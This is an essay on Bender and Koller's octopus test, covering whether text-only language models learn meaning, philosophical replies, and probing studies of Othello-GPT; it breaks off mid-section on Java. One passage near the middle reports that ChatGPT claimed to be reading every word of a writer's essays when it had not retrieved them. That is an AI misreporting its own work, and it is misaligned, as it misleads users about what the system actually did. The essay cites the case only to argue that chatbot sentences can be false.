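# Bender and Koller's octopus test: can a system trained only on text learn meaning?

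## What does the octopus test claim, and how have its predictions fared?

The octopus test is a thought experiment about whether a computer program can learn what language means from text alone. The linguists Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, published it in July 2020 to argue that it cannot. They aimed it at language models, programs that learn by predicting text. In training, a model receives a passage with a word hidden or the end cut off, and computes a probability for each word that might fill the gap. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the original word more probable. Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 were the best-known examples when the paper appeared. People still debate the test because ChatGPT and its rivals grew out of the same technique.

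Those arguments can be about whether a model's words mean anything, whether the model has some internal representation of the world, or whether it could pick out the objects its words name. A model might do well on one and badly on another.

The paper grew out of arguments on Twitter, where researchers debated in 2018 whether a model trained on raw text could learn the meaning of a sentence. The newsletter *Learning Meaning in NLP*, which reported the exchange, argued that predicting text gives some signal about meaning, but that a fuller grasp requires building more into the model. Bender later told Quanta Magazine that people kept insisting to her that the models did understand, and that Koller suggested answering them once, in a peer-reviewed paper. She said the paper did not put an end to these claims.

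### The story

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands, who send each other typed messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent deep-sea octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies with great accuracy. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

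At first this might work. A and B mostly exchanged trivial notes about their days, and such small talk has a social purpose, so the replies only have to be coherent as text.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. O has never encountered a coconut or a rope, and could not pick out either one from a pile of objects. O can only draw on how B answered similarly worded messages, perhaps ones about mangos and nails. So O replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this as a meaningful answer, but if so, A has supplied all of its meaning.

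Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for advice on turning them into a weapon. A useful reply requires connecting words to real sticks and a real bear, as well as some inventiveness. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the test at this point if the bear had not eaten A before A could notice the deception.

### Meaning as a relation

The story rests on a few definitions. *Form* is the observable side of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about by saying something. Bender and Koller hold that intents are always about something outside language, though that something may be abstract, such as a bank account or a purely hypothetical world. They then define meaning as a relation between the two:

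M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding, on this definition, means recovering i from e.

Between the words and the intent stands a third thing. The *standing meaning* of an expression is what it means in its language across all contexts of use. A language such as English supplies a second relation,

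C ⊆ E × S

which contains the pairs (e, s) of expressions and their standing meanings. A speaker with an intent i picks an expression e whose standing meaning s suits the occasion. The listener works back from e to s, and then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to get from s to i. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. The dictionary will not reveal that this means putting a hand inside one's coat; the listener has to work it out.

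Linguists disagree about what standing meanings are, and Bender and Koller do not choose among the theories. They require only that a standing meaning have an interpretation, such as a way to test whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. So C, like M, relates expressions to something outside language.

### The argument and its scope

With these definitions the argument is short:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, whether communicative intents or standing meanings that have an interpretation.
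2. A *form-only model*, a system trained on nothing but predicting strings, receives expressions and never the intents or things that went with them.
3. Expressions by themselves do not carry enough information to work out which intents or standing meanings belong to them.
4. Therefore a form-only model cannot learn M or C.

Bender and Koller therefore predict that, because people keep forming new intents, a form-only model's replies will eventually diverge from those of someone who understands, and that a sufficiently sensitive test will detect the difference.

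The blogger SE Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, objects to the definition of meaning in the first premise. Gyges calls the whole argument circular because it defines meaning as something beyond language and then observes that text is only language. This objection is hasty, since the third premise is a substantive claim. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a projection of A's and B's intents into linguistic form, and some projections retain enough information to reconstruct the original. But they call reconstruction from form alone "hopeless", citing research on children and two companion thought experiments, about computer code and unlabelled photographs.

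That research counters the claim that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. English-learning infants learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new label when the speaker was attending to the object with them, but not when the voice came from behind a screen. These findings are good evidence that children need company to learn a language. Bender and Koller extend them to machines by analogy, but they provide little evidence about a learner with a different kind of memory and thousands of lifetimes of text.

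The argument resembles the philosopher John Searle's older Chinese Room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions flawlessly by following written rules. Searle argues that this flawless behaviour doesn't amount to understanding, while Bender and Koller argue that a learner with only form would never achieve it. Their reason is the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols come to be connected to things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated it with a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary and finds every word explained by more Chinese words.

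Bender and Koller acknowledge that their second premise limits the argument to systems trained purely on string prediction. They exempt training data that marks relations of meaning, such as pairs of sentences labeled to show that one follows from the other, and text combined with photographs or with signs of whether a listener understood. They even count unit tests, the small checks programmers write to confirm that code gives the right output, as partial grounding for a learner whose developers have equipped it to interpret them. Grounding means any link between words and things outside language.

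Today's chatbots therefore fall outside the argument. Their developers start from a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and then train it further on instructions, human ratings, tasks with checkable answers and, in most cases, images. Gyges lists code execution, automated theorem provers and exam questions among these further signals, and concludes that such systems have access to meaning by Bender and Koller's own standard. Bender and Koller's paper supports only the weaker claim that the argument doesn't rule out understanding in these systems. It says that meaning could "conceivably" be learned with grounding data, to the extent that the data represents the speaker's intent.

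Bender and Koller accept that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in the way that grammar or similarity between words captures a useful but incomplete "reflection" of it. They do not accept that more text would help. However long the octopus listened, they argue, it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses to keep giving sensible replies without learning meaning, because people never run out of new things to say. They do not consider the possibility of a learner that generalises. People can add without having memorised every sum, and experiments can test whether text alone can teach a general rule of that sort.

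### GPT-2, GPT-3 and later base models

Bender and Koller ran a small test with GPT-2 in the role of the octopus. They gave it a message from someone who was being chased by a bear and had only sticks, and GPT-2 produced the line "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a more elaborate prompt, in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist what to do and GPT-2 had to complete the answer, and printed the first five completions. In one, the survivalist recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In another, the advice was to strap the sticks to one's chest, and in a third, to place them over one's head so that one's heart would stop and the fear would go away. In a version with Crocodile Dundee as the adviser, the advice was to hug the bear and die.

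The paper's most exact prediction, and the easiest to check, is about arithmetic. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave wrong numbers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into dialogue with no answer. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

The failures were weak evidence even at the time, as the computer scientist Julian Michael explained in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). The octopus practises imitating B, which is what the test asks it to do, whereas GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a plausible web page need not contain correct sums or sound advice. The completion that begins with "seven", for example, continues as passable fan fiction, with a scene between Elsa and Olaf from the film *Frozen*. People also write more readily about unusual things,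 such as black sheep, than about ordinary ones, so a good predictor of text may produce false or odd statements even when it has what it needs to produce true ones. A wrong answer from a base model can thus mean either that it lacks the ability or that the prompt failed to bring the ability out, which makes wrong answers weaker evidence than right ones.

OpenAI released GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, in June 2020, a month before the conference at which Bender and Koller presented their paper. The original GPT-3 was a pure language model. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of the paper's prompts, and Michael reports that it got the arithmetic right and, after some careful work on the prompt, produced reasonable advice about the bear. The bear result did not impress Michael, because the octopus story is about coping with something new, and GPT-3 may have been recalling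 roughly what the US National Park Service tells hikers. It also needed so much prompting that it would have been little help in an emergency. Still, GPT-3 was a large improvement on GPT-2. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2 had been "near zero" on common-sense knowledge and GPT-3 was "about two-thirds good".

Another early result is closer to the octopus's task of passing for a human writer. GPT-3's developers asked people to tell its news articles from real ones, and they were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Michael considers the test fair but very weak, because the readers could not question the author or raise a new subject.

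Later results on arithmetic have made it even clearer that the claim about "any pure LM" was wrong. In the same appendix, Bender and Koller cite DROP, a reading test whose questions require adding, counting or comparing facts from a paragraph, as a task that needs "interpretation of language into an external world", in this case the world of numbers. Elsewhere in the paper they recommend it as a more stringent test of understanding. Meta's Llama-3-70B, a base model from 2024, scores 79.7 on DROP, close to GPT-4's 80.9, according to figures collected in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026). The same base model correctly answers 93 per cent of questions in a hard set of grade-school science problems.

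There is less evidence on how well form-only models give practical advice. Gyges asserts that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult, but gives no scores. The main example is an early GPT-4 from March 2023, supposedly trained on text alone, which was asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, putting the laptop on the eggs and the bottle on the laptop, and balancing the nail on the bottle's cap. The answer is sensible and unlikely to have come from a manual. But a model trained on "text alone" may still have been trained on instructions and ratings, so the example may be better evidence about chatbots than about systems that, like the octopus, learn only from form.

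### Invented languages

A better test would be one that a model could not pass by recall, and Zimmerman and colleagues tried to build one. They tested the thesis that surface statistics, such as which symbols tend to follow which, can explain everything a language model does. This is a stronger thesis than Bender and Koller's, and they call it the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, after a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. They described the rules of made-up languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and ran each rule 50 times on each of five models: GPT-4o, Qwen with step-by-step "thinking" on, Qwen with it off, OLMo, and the base model Llama-3-70B.

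One set of rules used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In one condition, the task was to write a story in a new language built from these pairs. In another, the prompt listed the same pairs, but the task was to write an ordinary English story. If the models merely echoed their prompts, the two conditions should have given similar results. In GPT-4o's median run, rare pairs made up 57 per cent of all letter pairs in the first condition and 0.2 per cent in the second.

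A second set called for an extra, irrelevant verb, marked with the ending *-qw*, beside each main verb. When the instructions also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main one, the paired verbs became less similar in every model, even though neighbouring words in English text strongly tend to stay on one topic.

The hardest rules required translating between invented systems under about fifteen constraints at once. All five models' answers were closer to the answer key than random strings were, and Qwen with thinking sometimes matched a key exactly. In a variant whose correct answers shared no characters with the prompt, the median similarity to the key was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo and Llama, where 1 is a perfect match.

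Only Llama comes near the form-only condition. The other models had further training of kinds that Bender and Koller exempt, so their successes cannot count against the octopus argument. Llama's results were the weakest. On the story rules, its median share of rare pairs was 0.04 per cent when it was supposed to use them and zero when it was only supposed to see them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). It beat random strings on the easier translation task, but a model can score better on that task by copying pieces of the prompt. The harder variant prevented this, and Llama lost its advantage over strings drawn from a selected set of characters. The main evidence left against the argument is the shift in the verbs.

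Zimmerman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the parrot hypothesis fails "even for base-model LLMs". The verb result gives them some support, since the instruction named a relation between meanings and the output moved in the requested direction, but it is weak evidence for so general a conclusion. Llama's failures are no stronger as evidence for the parrot hypothesis, because Michael's point about GPT-2 also applies to Llama. A base model has not been trained to carry out requests, and may treat a page of invented grammar as a document to continue.

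### What a good answer proves

The arithmetic results refute a prediction that Bender and Koller made in print. They bear less directly on the main thesis, because Bender and Koller argue that a system without meaning will fail *some* sufficiently sensitive test. A model that passes many tests could still fail another, and a defender of the thesis can always propose a harder one. Michael therefore reads the octopus as an illustration rather than a diagnostic. He quotes Bender's comment in the conference chat that the point was to show what the octopus's input lacks, whatever its chances of fooling A.

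High test scores can be misleading. BERT did well on a test of argument comprehension until researchers added negated versions of the items, so that certain words no longer gave away the answers. Its performance then fell to chance. In 2015 Michael heard someone ask Leora Morgenstern, one of the people behind a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge, what to conclude if a statistical system passed it. She answered that the challenge would then not be "the test we thought it was". She turned out to be right, because systems later scored above 90 per cent while still failing other careful tests of understanding. But as Michael points out, if someone gives that answer every time a system passes a test, no evidence could change their mind.

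Even if a form-only model passed every typed test anyone could devise, this would not show that it could pick a coconut out of a pile, because that can't be tested over a telegraph. Nor would it show whether the model had recovered A's intent or had produced the right string some other way, with A supplying the meaning as before. One could still deny that such a model understands, but that is Searle's position. Bender and Koller's argument was supposed to work without it, because they predicted that the model's behaviour would break down. A defender who no longer expects a breakdown can rely only on the definition of meaning.

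## Does meaning require reference to things or an intention to communicate?

Bender and Koller expected some readers to reject their definition of meaning, and defended it in the same paper. They wrote that they had made it as general as they could, and insisted only on a link to something outside language. In their view, a link from sentences to some deeper kind of grammar would not be enough. A model might well learn such a link from text, and the link would leave out the intents that people use language to convey.

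The octopus might lack reference, the relation between the word "coconut" and coconuts. It might also lack an intention to tell A something about coconuts. Some critics argue that meaning does not depend on reference, some that the octopus's words refer anyway, and some that words can have meaning without anyone intending it.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, begin with terms that have no referent. Nobody can point to what "justice" or "wit" refers to. A perpetual motion machine cannot exist, yet people understand the phrase. They can also reason about the king of San Francisco, for example by inferring that he would probably live in the Presidio. Other terms have a referent that does not determine their meaning. People once used "the morning star" and "the evening star" without knowing that both were Venus.

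Even words for ordinary objects are hard to define by what they refer to. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or sell stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use a pheromone as a stamp. Nobody thought of these cases when learning the word. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a stamp is, very roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that it will be delivered. The concept depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and changes when they do. For example, once credit cards existed, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

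They take another example from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation

f = m · a

does not define force, mass or acceleration individually. It states how the three are related, and someone can think meaningfully about force with only a hazy idea of what forces ultimately are.

Conceptual role theories hold that a concept's meaning is its *conceptual role*, the way it relates to other concepts. On this view, an octopus that has learned that coconuts grow on palms, have hard shells and contain a drinkable liquid already has part of the meaning of "coconut".

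The examples weaken Bender and Koller's argument less than Piantadosi and Hill suppose. They describe the octopus test as assuming that reference determines meaning, but Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intents, which need not concern real objects. A word without a referent is therefore not a counterexample. Conceptual roles might even satisfy the definition, since the concepts in someone's head are not strings of text. The important disagreement is over whether a learner could work out those roles from text alone.

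Piantadosi and Hill think that a system trained only on text could learn meaning, because people's use of concepts produced the text. Similarly, astronomers can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the Moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a 1980 paper by the physicist Norman Packard and others, which showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of only one. Their third example is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Although it is never given a zinc ion, it often arranges a protein's side chains correctly around the place where the ion belongs.

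Piantadosi and Hill call it an empirical question whether text preserves enough information about concepts. These analogies do not answer that question, but they show that nobody can settle it just by pointing out that the input is only text.

Bender and Koller considered whether a network's internal representations might count as meanings, and replied that these have no interpretation and would not enable anyone to build a coconut catapult. Piantadosi and Hill argue that one cannot tell which meanings a system has from its training data or architecture, and must examine how its internal states relate to one another. They cite studies in which those relations looked more like human ones as models improved.

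They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which, like colour, is relevant to some concepts and not to others. It is surely relevant to "coconut", and they concede that the octopus could not find one. But the word "water" had meaning before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, even though people could not then pick it out by its chemical composition. On this account, a word can have more or less meaning for someone, and words have some meaning for the octopus.

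Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two senses of intention. In the first, speakers intend a meaning if their words come from an internal representation of it. Language models convert internal states into words, so if those states have conceptual roles, the words express an intended meaning. In the second, speakers intend to achieve something by speaking, which requires planning. Piantadosi and Hill think large models probably plan implicitly, though less well than people do. Their first reply depends on the theory of conceptual roles, and their second was largely a conjecture when they made it.

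### Borrowed reference

Other philosophers accept that reference matters but use Saul Kripke's account of names to argue that the octopus's words do refer. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, gives the example of Martha, who has lived for years in a remote part of the South Pacific and has never heard of Barack Obama. Then a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If Martha repeats the rumour or asks who Obama is, she is talking about Obama, even though her only belief about him is false. On Kripke's account, she can do this because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to Obama.

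The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. They argued that the words in a model's training text are more than bare shapes because people have used them to refer to things, and that this history determines what the model's words refer to.

Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that they don't need this one. People mostly use names automatically, so once they have learned a name, they need only refrain from deciding to use it differently. But when a speaker first learns a name, something has to ensure that they carry on its existing use. An intention does this in people, and training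 does it in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as people used them in the training text.

"Coconut" is not a name, but Koch extends the argument to some general words, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar point in the 1970s. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which other people could tell them apart. Similarly, the octopus got "coconut" from A, who has handled coconuts, and uses the word as A does. So its word may well refer to coconuts, even if it would not recognise one. Bender and Koller's test is to pick a coconut out of a pile, but many people could not pass an equivalent test for many of their own words.

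However, if the octopus's word refers at all, it does so the first time the octopus uses it, before the octopus has worked out anything about coconuts. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that the octopus has learned much. Some critics do not accept that a model's words refer even in this way. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's uses of names are not connected to human chains of communication, though its sentences can still be true or false.

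### Words that nobody intends

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all of these replies. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a speaker called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to. They extend the point to all words. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to settle which one a speaker is using. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British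 English and about footwear in Canadian English. The intention can be unconscious. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and that this concept explains why she says "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have nothing like this. Software first splits the text into tokens chosen for efficiency, which often do not match units of meaning. The network then computes with vectors, or lists of numbers, just as it would if they stood for amino acids. They say it encodes "bat" as the same vector in either sense. Since training only teaches the model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it could be said to intend.

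They do not think borrowing from a community can fill the gap. A speaker who defers to others has acquired a concept from them, which a model cannot do, and a causal link alone from coconuts to a vector is not enough, since most effects do not represent their causes. They do not think conceptual roles can fill it either. They grant that the word "and" may get its meaning from the rules for reasoning with it. But an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages without meaning "and". The pattern has that meaning only if the things it connects are already meaningful statements.

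Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why chatbots' answers seem meaningful by comparing them to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell an English sentence. Readers treat the trail as if a competent speaker had written it. With chatbots, this pretence is often worthwhile because it leads people to true beliefs.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but deny that words need them to have meaning, even words produced by people. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false and would lose the point in a trivia contest. The speaker did not intend to use the word "rats", but it kept its usual meaning. A doctor might also write "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child and accidentally send it to a nurse. If the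 nurse then carries out a test, she has followed the doctor's instructions, because the message had meaning even though the doctor did not intend it for her.

On their account, a sound or mark is a particular word because of how it was produced. People store words in a mental network, where several related words may become active at once, and they say the most active one. The stored item is the word "racket", in the sense of a loud noise, if a chain of speakers connects it to the origin of that word. Similarly, a language model represents "racket" by different numbers when it occurs near "tennis" and "serve" than when it occurs near "din" and "banging". Hattiangadi and Schoubye are therefore right about "bat" only at the first step of processing, before the network has taken the context into account.

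This account also explains Sita's case without appealing to her intentions. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false. When a speaker's selection differs from their intention, as in the slip about rats, the selection determines what the word means.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that people who make slips still have a concept of rats and still intend to speak English. A slip shows that a speaker need not intend each particular word, but it does not show that a system with no intentions can produce words. To support that further claim, Stone and Stojnić compare language models to chess programs, whose outputs count as moves even though the programs do not intend to follow the rules. The comparison is good because developers build language models to continue text in English and other languages, whereas an ant is not set up to write.

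Words that depend on context are harder. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point to "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", where either woman might be wearing the glasses and either might own them. They say only the speaker's intention can settle who is meant. Stone and Stojnić hold that rules of the language settle it, sometimes against what the speaker intended. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although it would make perfect sense as a reference to Thatcher. It is far from clear that such rules can settle every case. But if they can't, that would show only that some of a chatbot's sentences have no definite meaning.

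Critics of chatbots also have a reason to want chatbots' sentences to mean something, since a meaningless sentence can't be false. In 2025 ChatGPT's replies to the writer Amanda Guinzburg stated that it was reading "every word" of her essays, when it had not retrieved them. Critics would naturally object that this was false. Overall, Stone and Stojnić have the better argument about whether the words themselves have meaning. They deliberately leave open whether the chatbot means anything by them.

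### The vector grounding problem

Another question is whether anything inside the model is about coconuts. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) name this question after Harnad's older symbol grounding problem. They distinguish five things people call grounding: a representation's links to the senses, to other words, to a store of knowledge, to other speakers' usage through conversation, and to the thing it represents. They argue that only the last would solve the problem. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

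In the version of their paper published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. A pattern of activity that appears in a network whenever the text is about coconuts could carry information about them indirectly, because coconuts affected the people who wrote the text. The selection condition excludes accidental cases such as smoke, which carries information about fire but does not have the function of doing so.

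That condition is difficult for a form-only model to meet. Training selects the model's internal states because they help predict text, and it is debatable whether tracking coconuts is part of their function or only a side effect. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière made their case particularly for models that developers had trained further on human ratings. Raters can favour an answer because it is true, which gives the training a more direct connection to the world. But Bender and Koller's argument does not cover such models. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding, and they say that a grounded model might still understand nothing.

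Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to any view on which only the further training brings reference. If a base model were already so good that the ratings changed nothing in it, there would be two identical networks, and only the one that had gone through the further training would refer to anything. Søgaard finds this absurd. It is odd, but anyone who explains reference by history must accept cases of this kind, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of how it was made.

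Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that history matters but thinks it doesn't explain how a model uses what it has inherited. People can't look inside each other's heads for the link between a word and a thing, so they judge whether someone is referring to Paris by how that person uses the word, tells cases apart and accepts corrections. Rhee argues that a model can have a derivative form of reference if training has turned these patterns of use into stable numerical relations, though it does not refer as people do.

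### Three disagreements about a coconut

Suppose the octopus sends A the message "Try a smaller coconut." Koch, like Stone and Stojnić, has good reasons to think these words mean something. A could follow the advice, and it might turn out to be bad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasoning is less damaging here than it is for language models, because the octopus has intentions, even if it can't form the right ones about coconuts. It is lonely and wants A to keep writing.

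Bender and Koller's argument is mainly about a separate question, whether the octopus knows what the words mean. Julian Michael read the octopus as an illustration of what text leaves out. Piantadosi and Hill agree that text leaves something out but think the octopus still knows part of the meaning. Koch's argument does not help answer this question, because Martha's word refers to Obama even though she knows almost nothing about him.

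Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer a more direct argument. They describe a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same internal numbers, so nothing inside it would reflect the difference. That would be a serious problem for the view that the model knows what its words mean. But such a community is hard to imagine. People write that coconuts fall from trees because coconuts do fall from trees, and a community that meant something else by every word would need a world, or a set of concepts, with the same structure as ours.

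The final question is whether the speaker means anything by the words. The octopus at least wants to keep A company. Opinions about chatbots vary widely. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would consist of, given how it works.

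Bender has not softened her view. She and her co-authors wrote in a 2021 paper on stochastic parrots that the meaning people find in a model's text is an illusion that comes from their own grasp of language. In 2025 she argued in a public debate at the Computer History Museum in California that chatbots do not understand. In *The AI Con*, published that year, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call them "synthetic text extruding machines". Her claim that chatbots do not understand goes further than the octopus argument, which does not cover today's systems.

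Researchers were divided even before ChatGPT appeared. In a 2022 survey of people working on natural language processing, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The question did not specify which sense, so two people who gave opposite answers may have agreed about what such a model could do.

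## Can a model trained only on sequences learn the state of the world behind them?

Bender and Koller argued that the numbers inside a neural network cannot be standing meanings because the numbers have no interpretation. Researchers can test part of this claim. If a pattern inside a model reliably correlates with a fact about the situation that produced the model's input, and the model's output depends on the pattern as it should depend on the fact, then the pattern has an obvious interpretation. A *world model*, in this sense, is an internal representation of that situation's state that the system uses to make its predictions.

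### Probes and interventions

A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, one layer after another. To find out whether these contain a given fact, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that receives the activations and has to report the fact. They train it on examples with known answers and then test it on new ones, while the network itself stays as it was. The simplest kind is a linear probe,

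p = softmax(W · x)

where x is the list of activations, W is a table of weights that the probe learns, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it succeeds only if the network has already put the fact into an easily readable form. A probe with several layers can find more, but it may be working out the answer by itself.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the network might never use it. To test whether it does, researchers use an *intervention*. They change the activations until the probe decodes a different fact, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match.

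### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both methods to the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board. These colours can change many times in a game, but a transcript lists only the squares played.

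Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small relative of GPT-2, to predict the next move in such transcripts. Its vocabulary had 60 items, one for each square that players can fill, but the researchers didn't tell it that the items were squares or that there was a board. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another on part of a collection of about 140,000 human games, mostly from championships. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

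Memorising games cannot explain the model's low error rate. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on data that left out every game starting with one of these moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Two-layer probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. On an untrained network they were wrong about 26 per cent of the time, so most of the improvement must have come from what Othello-GPT had learned.

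*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network codes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white, so a disc's code changes at every move even if its colour stays the same. Linear probes trained on these labels were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for probes trained on black and white. This makes it much harder to argue that the probe, rather than the network, computed the state of the board.

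### Changing one disc

A game of Othello starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens at D3. This traps the white disc on D4, which turns black, and leaves White with only the disc on E5. White can now play C3, C5 or E3, each of which traps a black disc between the new white disc and the one on E5.

Now suppose a researcher edits the model's activations so that the probe reads D4 as white again. The network labels discs relative to the player about to move, which is White, so the edit changes D4 from "yours" to "mine". On the edited board C3 is illegal, because that diagonal no longer has a black disc to trap. White can still play C5 and E3, and can also play D2, D6 and F4, which trap black discs against D4.

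The transcript still consists of the single move D3, so a model that predicted moves directly from the transcript would still predict C3, C5 and E3. If the model's predictions switch to the five moves that fit the edited board, it must be using its internal record of D4 to choose them. It can't have copied them from a game in its training data, because no legal game could reach the edited board. The first move always leaves four black discs and one white disc, and the edited board has three black and two white.

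Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 positions that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it could not. They compared the legal moves on the edited board with an equal number of the model's top predictions, counting as errors both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Without an edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors on the first set and 2.59 on the second. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. They had to repeat the edit in successive layers, because the next layer could otherwise restore the disc's old colour from earlier information.

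Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simple addition,

x′ = x + αv

where v is the direction in the activations that their probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the push. Changing a disc's colour in this way left 0.10 errors on average. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that recent philosophical work holds that an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour and the system's use of it explains why the behaviour succeeds. Othello-GPT's record of the board meets this standard. Its activations therefore have an interpretation, although researchers found it by comparing the activations with board states that the model never received.

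Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, they were wrong 2.8 to 6.2 per cent of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at the game.

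Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99 per cent accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. But the alignment method they describe maps the activations of one model onto those of another, both trained on transcripts, and measures how similar they become. A high score is good evidence that different networks organise the game in much the same way, but weaker evidence that any of them matches a board. The similarity would still be surprising if each network had found its own accidental shortcuts.

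### Programs without a computer

Bender and Koller's thought experiment about Java concerns another domain with exact rules. They chose a programming language because its meaning is easy to define. A program e, when it runs, computes a function i from inputs to outputs, and the meaning of Java is the relation

J ⊆ E × I

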